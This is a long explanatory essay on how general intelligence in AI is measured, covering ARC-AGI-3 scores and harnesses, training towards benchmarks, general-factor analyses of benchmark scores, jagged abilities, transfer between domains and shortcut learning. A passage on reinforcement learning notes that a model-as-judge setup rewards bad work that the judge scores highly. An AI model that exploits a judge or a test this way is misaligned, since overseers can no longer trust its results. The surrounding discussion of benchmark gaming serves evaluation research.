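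Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a serious gap, but the size of the penalty for such a gap is partly arbitrary. A score of zero would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%, and few tests of ability are precise enough to distinguish 1% from 0%. Fourati also points out that the coherence scores are closer than the ordinary averages to the models' results on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but with so few models, that could easily be a coincidence.

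The measure also gives a strange result for some people. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90% by the ordinary average but only about 38% by Fourati's measure, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Fourati could remove hearing from the list of essential abilities, but then someone would have to decide which gaps matter, because no averaging rule can decide that.

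### Tests made for people

Tests made for people also depend on facts about people. Vocabulary is a useful part of an IQ test because adults from similar backgrounds have heard roughly similar amounts of language, so someone who knows more words has probably learned more from it. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a large vocabulary may reflect only the amount of training text. Repeating digits backwards is hard for people because they can hold only a few in mind, but the digits stay in a model's input throughout the task.

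One reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues use these tasks to check whether a system can do what an educated adult can do, not to infer a hidden general ability the way an IQ test does. They test the narrow abilities separately so that solving a task some other way doesn't hide a weakness. This partly answers the objection, but it works better for failures than for successes. A model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday lacks an ability that people have, whatever the reason. But full marks in mathematics could come from mathematical ability or from practice on very similar questions.

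### Puzzles that nobody has seen

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to remove the advantage of practice. In the first version, published in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each task has a different rule, and the tasks require only basic ideas about objects and shapes.

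Scores on version 1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. Larger language models alone made little difference. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, attributes the breakthrough to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People need about 300 seconds for one of its tasks, compared with 30 for a version 1 task. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%.

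Version 3 replaced the still puzzles with small games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change of format since 2019. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge in later, harder levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would beat no more than once in 10,000 tries.

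Scores on version 3 depend on how quickly a player learns. For each level it completes, an AI gets the square of the ratio of human actions to its own. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the AI completed half the levels.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but a game could qualify if two of the ten people who tried it finished it. The number of actions an AI has to match is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

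### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When version 3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

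The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the history of a long game so that it fits into the model's input.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Astra recorded rules and plans in a compact notation it invented as it played, and it wasted few moves once it understood a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they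 completed.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It does not specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

### Where the ability lies

In March, the foundation had argued against harnesses. Its researchers had tested Claude Opus 4.6 with one that a Duke University team had built around a few public games. On a variant of one game, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another it stayed at 0%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concluded that a specially engineered harness can contain its makers' knowledge of particular games without helping on others. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence without counting the work of the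 people who had prepared it.

OpenAI had a different complaint about the official setup, which The Decoder reported discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of keeping this reasoning and compressing older material. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are only fair if every model gets the same setup. Both had a point, which is presumably why ARC Prize now reports results for both setups.

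TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness with Astra's top score. The strongest evidence is a run in which ARC Prize turned off Astra's reasoning setting. With the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7%, far above its score at maximum reasoning with the Standard harness.

The headline is overstated, though. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Both models used that harness, so it cannot explain the difference. The adapter relies on general features that, as TNW acknowledges, any developer can use, and it is not built around particular games. It also makes the conditions closer to those for people, who remember their reasoning from move to move. A chess player who forgot her analysis after every move would play much worse, even if she could still analyse a position as well as before.

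In ARC Prize's results with the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, the model did more of its work in the visible notes, which the harness preserved. If so, the model can work out the rules itself, and much of the 37-point gap comes from losing what it had already worked out.

The gap still shows a weakness. With the Standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down, and Astra did not do this well enough to finish the task. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, which is reasonable because a person on a long project also has to choose what to record. The adapter also does not solve the memory problem that Hendrycks and colleagues found. It preserves information during a game but does not change the model's parameters,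 so it gives the model no lasting memory of what it learned.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, though by its own standard the foundation could have declared the benchmark beaten. Its March paper had set the target as human-level efficiency on unfamiliar games, and OpenAI quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games are a small sample of those skills. Unlike starting a business or raising a child, each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

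A finite test is better at revealing a gap between AI and people than at proving that none is left. ARC Prize describes its target as the remaining gap, which moves as AI improves, and the foundation replaces every beaten test with a harder one. A sceptic might say that it will therefore never admit that AGI has arrived. However, the case for AGI would become much stronger if designers kept looking for new kinds of task that are easy for people but hard for AI, and could no longer find any.

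### Training towards the test

Developers can also raise a model's score without making it much more general. The crudest way is to train the model on the test questions, which ARC Prize tries to prevent by keeping them private. ARC Prize's March paper describes a subtler method. A developer has a model invent and solve new tasks of the same kind, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such tasks, the private questions differ only in their details from those the model has trained on.

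The foundation believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC uses these colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC, so the model had almost certainly trained on ARC material. The test does not show how much the training raised the model's score, and the material could have come from the public tasks, which have been online for years.

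Version 3 has better protection, with 25 public games and 110 private ones that use largely different rules. ARC Prize also asks companies not to retain test data. It compares scores on the public games with scores on the private games it uses for commercial models. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing which set is harder, but the March paper describes the public games as easier and the current testing policy describes them as harder.

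These precautions do not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style. ARC Prize says it wants to exclude systems prepared this way, but a score alone cannot show how a developer trained a model. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% could therefore mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar things, or mainly better at this type of game.

Earlier results are a reason for caution. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 but 7.8% on version 3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.6% on version 3. Strict scoring makes the drop look larger, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning may too. Still, a high score on one set of unfamiliar puzzles clearly did not guarantee a high score on the next.

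Developers also choose which results to publish. TNW cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean running a test under different conditions until the score improves. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered the less suspicious explanation that scores often change just before a launch because developers are still adjusting the model and the harness.

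Scores are most informative in the first days of a new kind of test, before anyone has had time to practise for it. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, although a harness with better memory might have raised them. If Astra and its successors have gained a general ability to learn, they should do well on the first day of whatever test replaces ARC-AGI-3.

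## One general ability or many narrow ones

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. This could be because models have a single broad ability that helps with everything, or because developers have trained them on many skills separately. The difference matters most for unfamiliar tasks. A model with a broad ability should cope with them reasonably well, while a model with many separate skills may lack the one it needs. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to models.

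### Spearman and the general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, lay behind this pattern, now known as the positive manifold. Psychologists measure it with correlations, which run from −1 (high scores on one test go with low scores on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the scores rise and fall exactly together). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between different mental tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50.

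Principal component analysis is a common way to measure how much of the variation in a set of scores follows one pattern. It works as follows:

1. Put every test on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical spread), so that each test has a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one test-taker to another, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue.
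4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the components already found. Repeat until there are as many components as tests.

The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so dividing the first one by that number gives the share of the total variation that the first component explains. If the component's weights are all positive, researchers call it a general factor. Someone who scores high on it tends to be above average on every test. In people, it usually explains 40 to 50% of the variation.

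That share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the general factor accounts for 54% of the variation in a set of twelve tests but 75% in a set of two. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable. Some researchers prefer factor analysis, a related method that tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, which also changes the percentages.

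### Why a factor need not be a cause

A general factor is a statistical pattern in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity, such as the brain's speed or efficiency, produces it.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests could correlate without a general ability. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, half of the skills each test uses, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the figure for real tests. Principal component analysis would find a strong general factor in these scores, even though no general ability produced them.

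Skills may also start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more history, and reading history improves her reading. After some years, the two skills are correlated even though they have no common source. Finding a general factor in language models would therefore not show whether they have one ability or many.

### The general factor in language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded benchmark scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of each other, so the researchers reduced the sample to 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and academic subjects. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

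This general factor is stronger than the one found in people, partly because the measurements contain less random error, which weakens correlations. Models do not get tired, and some of the tests had thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery. All of them used text, and none tested spatial ability, which is why Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence".

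They also asked whether the factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill. Krakauer reads them as concluding that it reflected achievement, but they wrote only that the matter "remains to be determined". Their data could not settle the question because none of the tests measured reasoning about unfamiliar problems well.

Studies of newer models have found a factor of similar strength. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, with 96 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) and twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation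 of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, although up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

The evidence for one general ability depends heavily on the choice of tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models tasks from psychology instead of ordinary AI benchmarks, and the first component accounted for only 39% of the variance in scores. Scores on different working memory tests were almost unrelated in models, with a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.32 in people. The models therefore differ from people in how their abilities relate to each other, not just in how strong those abilities are.

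Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that the tests do not yet cover enough aspects of ability. Zhu points out that the number also depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, since a more permissive rule led another group to find eight.

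### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models grew and then shrank. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation (the eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03).

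He summarises such a list with a measure called effective dimensionality:

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

This measure equals 1 if one component accounts for everything and 5 if five components are equally large. The published eigenvalues add up to 5.03 (a small discrepancy, since they should total 5), and their squares add up to 20.39. Squaring 5.03 gives 25.30, and dividing that by 20.39 gives about 1.2, so the five benchmarks came close to measuring a single thing.

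Krakauer then split the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his interpretation, the factor was strongest when every company was taking the same approach, building larger models and training them on more text. It weakened as companies began to specialise, especially after reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived, which did better at hard mathematics and science than at tasks that depend on recall.

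The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this. It comes from four models, and one unusual model among four can produce a large second component. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for the significance test he used elsewhere. The share had also dropped to 80% before the reasoning models came out. By then, strong models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so small random differences made up more of the remaining variation, which lowers correlations even if no company specialises. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

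He also removed the general factor from the five benchmark scores and found that the leftovers were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24. He takes this to mean that improving one ability weakens others. However, the calculation would give nearly the same average without any such trade-off. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's leftovers must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero elsewhere. This makes the average correlation about −0.25 if the leftovers vary by similar amounts. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. The leftovers for competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were those for school mathematics and programming, which suggests that there may be narrower abilities beneath the general one.

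Zhu's 79% comes from far more models and more recent ones. Because Zhu and Krakauer used different tests and models, the general factor could still have weakened somewhat, but it clearly did not disappear when reasoning models arrived.

### Progress, size and shared training data

A general factor can also appear because models keep improving. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in law, and another scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in law. Two models from 2026 follow the same pattern, one with 80 in mathematics and 90 in law, the other with 90 in mathematics and 80 in law. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models it is 0.95, because the later models are better at both. A researcher who ignored the dates would find a general factor accounting for 97% of the variation.

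Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering many years. Two models released six years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can adjust for this by estimating how much each score rises with release date and analysing what is left. In Krakauer's data, the adjustment reduced the first component from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no fall. The adjustment may also remove too much. If developers had found a way to improve models' general reasoning, the improvement would appear in later models, and subtracting the effect of time would hide it.

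Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects the number of parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54. The general factor could still be real, since a larger model may be better at everything. But a high correlation across models of very different sizes is weak evidence about how two models of the same size differ.

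Shared training data is harder to adjust for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which contain law, medicine, history and programming together. A company that gathers more of this text, or cleans it better, will improve its model in all these subjects at once. The scores will then correlate even if learning one subject did nothing for the others. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can work on all of them.

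### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remained after the general factor. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated missing scores from similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline statistically significant, but it had a recognisable meaning. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively bad at understanding images and video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

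Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because companies pay to improve each one. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since its skill at Go didn't help it do anything else. Early language models seemed closer to the deep one, because training on general web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

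Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's focus on programming and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if one ability improved everything. But companies might spend this way even in a mostly deep world if the data gave them a small advantage over competitors.

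### Uneven ability

A strong general factor seems hard to reconcile with the common experience of seeing a language model do one task brilliantly and then fail at another that looks easier. People often call this jagged intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the term for systems that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones. In people, she writes, one skill is often a good guide to related skills.

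One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the answer. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant additions like this. Mitchell's idea of jaggedness therefore includes giving inconsistent answers to what a person would see as the same question.

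Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the word a little differently in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Their "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may be on opposite sides. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4 and some of whom worked without AI.

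One set of 18 tasks, which included inventing and marketing a new shoe, was inside the frontier. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. Another task, outside the frontier, was to recommend a business strategy from a spreadsheet and some interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it, because they could not tell from the task that it was outside the frontier.

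These results concern GPT-4. Later models are much more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box known to be empty. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got text, although the text added no information about the state of the game. The 11 people who played did about equally well with pictures and with text.

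A late-2026 example is GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human standard on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 when a harness preserved its reasoning. It did much worse when it had to choose what to write down, though few people would consider that the harder part of the game.

Ability looks uneven partly because people use themselves as the standard. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave pattern puzzles made of letters and numbers to a small group of volunteers, who got about 44% right. An earlier study found that people got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures. The best models did better than the volunteers on the text version. A test designer who thought in text would find the gap between people's two scores strange.

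### Why ability is uneven

Mitchell traces the unevenness to how models learn. A language model learns from text that people wrote, while a child explores, has a body and cares about what happens. On this view, models will keep making unhumanlike errors even as their scores rise. Each generation of models has had strange failures, which fits this view, but the view does not predict which tasks a model will fail at. Many failures, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have also gone away even though the models still have no bodies.

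Gaps in the training data give a more specific explanation. Models do well on tasks that resemble many of their training examples and worse on others. People cannot see this resemblance, so the boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly seems arbitrary. Developers can add examples of whatever the model gets wrong, which would explain why old failures disappear while new ones keep appearing on other tasks.

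Reinforcement learning adds a further bias, because it needs a score for every attempt. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test code in seconds, at almost no cost, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a consultant gave the interviews enough weight. Developers can ask people to judge such work, but this is slow and expensive. They can also use another model as the judge, but then training rewards any bad work that the judge scores highly. This explanation predicts large gains in mathematics and programming and smaller ones in advice, strategy and other work without a definite answer.

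Other failures come from a missing or weak part of the system, such as poor vision or the lack of lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in GPT-5. Haznitrama and colleagues separated failures to read the task from failures to think about it. In the box game, weaker models often tried to open boxes that did not exist, which suggests that they had misread the picture. Stronger models mostly made other errors, such as reopening boxes they had already found empty. A better image reader might fix the weaker models' errors but would do less to fix the stronger models' errors.

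All of these causes probably contribute. The bias towards checkable tasks matters less if skills transfer from one task to another. If practice at mathematics makes a model better at strategy, developers can train it on tasks they can check and still get a broadly capable system.

### Whether training in one domain improves others

Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show whether skills learned in one domain transfer to others, because they do not identify what caused the scores. To test for transfer, researchers have to train a model in one domain and measure how its performance changes in the others.

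*To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), an early study by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues, compared small language models trained only on text with others also trained on computer code. Adding code improved performance on reasoning problems in ordinary language by up to about 8% relative to the text-only models, but most of the benefit was in programming, where the models became twelve times better.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models that had received further training for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. To find out why, the researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that learned by imitating written solutions often got worse at tasks outside mathematics, while those trained by reinforcement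 learning kept their other abilities and often improved at them. Copies with similar mathematics scores could therefore differ a lot in their other abilities.

How well training transfers depends on the target domain as well as the training method. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled problems with checkable answers in six domains for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other domains, but they improved at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables mainly when the training included problems of the same type. Cheng and colleagues suggested that the models' original training text had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in other domains could bring out knowledge the models already had.

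These results do not exactly fit either of Epoch AI's worlds. Training one skill can improve others, so skills are not completely separate, but the gains are uneven, and sometimes improving one skill makes another worse. Some of the spread is also unwelcome, because training on a narrow task can change a model's values. The experiments used fairly small models and tasks with checkable answers, so they do not show whether practice on such tasks improves decisions that nobody can check, which is the question that matters most here.

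### How both can be true

A general factor compares models with each other, while unevenness concerns the differences between one model's abilities. The two are compatible, as these invented scores illustrate:

| | Mathematics | Law | Programming | Reading clock faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 80 | 15 |

Each model beats the previous one by regular steps on every test, so every correlation between tests is exactly 1. The first component accounts for 100% of the variation, and the effective dimensionality is 1. The general factor is as strong as it can be, even though Model C is excellent at mathematics and can hardly read a clock.

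Principal component analysis cannot detect this weakness because it begins by subtracting the average score on each test. A score of 15 on clock faces then counts as a strong result, since it is the best of the three. If all the models had scored zero, the test would have had no variation and so no effect on the analysis. If we added a ten-year-old who scored 20 in mathematics, 5 in law, 0 in programming and 95 on clock faces, the scores would no longer fit on one scale, because the child would be far below the models on three tests and far above them on the fourth.

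Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in real models. One factor accounted for most of the differences among 156 models on standard benchmarks, and the ten models they examined closely were much better with text than with images.

A general score is therefore useful for comparing models. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so the narrower abilities added a little information. If a new model has a much higher average than an old one, it will probably do better on a similar test that neither has taken, though both may still do badly. A company that wants a model to read gauges in a factory can use the general score to decide which models to try, but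 it has to test them on the gauges before relying on any.

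## Pattern-finding and understanding

A model that reads a factory's gauges correctly in every test might have learned how the angle of a needle corresponds to a number, or it might have learned that photographs from the boiler room nearly always show a high reading. Both count as pattern-finding. People who say that AI systems "only" find patterns usually mean that the systems don't understand what they are doing, however good their answers are. That may be true of the model that recognises the boiler room, but it is less obviously true of the one that reads the needle.

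### The sceptical argument

The argument behind "only" usually runs as follows:

1. AI systems learn regularities in their training data.
2. Regularities in data are neither causes nor meanings.
3. Understanding something requires a grasp of its causes or, in the case of language, of what the words mean.
4. AI systems therefore do not understand.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award, is the best-known critic of how AI handles causes. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) quotes his remark that "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". Curve fitting means finding a formula that passes close to a set of points. The formula can predict new points between the old ones without explaining why the points lie where they do.

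Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that this limits what purely statistical systems can do. He divides questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer has fallen. The second is intervention, such as whether pushing the needle down would bring on a storm. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether yesterday's storm would have happened if the air pressure had stayed high. Someone with perfect records of barometers and storms could still get the question about the needle wrong.

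In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. After listening long enough, it can imitate one islander's messages convincingly. But when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

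AI systems learn regularities, but this description gives very little information about them, because "regularity" covers both Newton's law of gravitation and the tendency of boiler-room gauges to read high.

Pearl is right that a record of what happens together does not reveal what causes what. However, AI systems also learn from the results of interventions. Text includes reports of experiments, so a language model can learn that a drug helped patients in a randomised trial, and reinforcement learning lets a system learn from the results of its own actions. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability theory can express questions about causes, without special causal mathematics. Even so, someone has to supply assumptions about what changes when a person intervenes, because observations alone do not contain them.

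The octopus thought experiment shows that a good imitation of conversation is possible without a grasp of meaning. It is weaker evidence about current models, which can give sensible advice about bears and often train on images as well as text. Never having met a bear does not set a model apart from most people, who learned about bears mainly from words and pictures.

The argument also relies on a hasty inference from the data a system learns from to what it learns. A detective sees only the clues, not the crime, but can still work out who did it. Similarly, the best way to predict some data may be to represent whatever produced them. Whether a system has done so is a factual question, and the answer differs between systems.

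### Rulers and other shortcuts

Shortcut learning happens when a system learns a pattern that gives the right answers in its training data but is not the one its developers wanted it to learn. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A 2018 paper reported that the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The developers had not noticed that rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in the training images and seldom beside benign ones.

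Some invented numbers show how well such a shortcut can work. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs:

| | Ruler | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 150 | 50 |
| Benign | 50 | 750 |

A system that calls a lesion malignant whenever it detects a ruler in the photograph will be right 90% of the time. If the next clinic has the same share of cancers but puts a ruler in every photograph, the system will call every lesion malignant and be right only 20% of the time. If that clinic instead never uses rulers, the system will be right 80% of the time but miss every cancer.

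The same numbers illustrate Pearl's distinction between association and intervention. Of the photographs with a ruler, 75% show cancer. Putting a ruler beside every lesion would leave the share of cancers at 20%, because rulers do not cause cancer. In Pearl's notation, P(cancer | ruler) is 75% and P(cancer | do(ruler)) is 20%.

Networks take shortcuts because training rewards any feature that reduces the error, and the wrong feature is often easier to detect. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that networks may rely on the background or texture of an image instead of the object in it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that could reach 99% accuracy by learning which hospital watermarks go with disease. More data from the same hospitals would not help.

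People take shortcuts too. A pupil may learn that "altogether" means "add" and get through a worksheet without reading the questions properly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to shortcuts and suggests that all learning systems, biological or artificial, may be prone to them. Even so, accuracy on familiar photographs cannot establish that a system recognises cancer, because it may be relying on a shortcut.

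### Kiwis and irrelevant details

Mitchell's kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study that looked for shortcuts in how models do arithmetic. The researchers turned 100 school word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. For one test, they added irrelevant remarks like the one about the small kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B correctly found that 88 kiwis were picked on Sunday, but then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190.

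| Model | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In another problem, someone buys school supplies costing $291, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. School problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a model can do well in training by finding a use for every number. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data.

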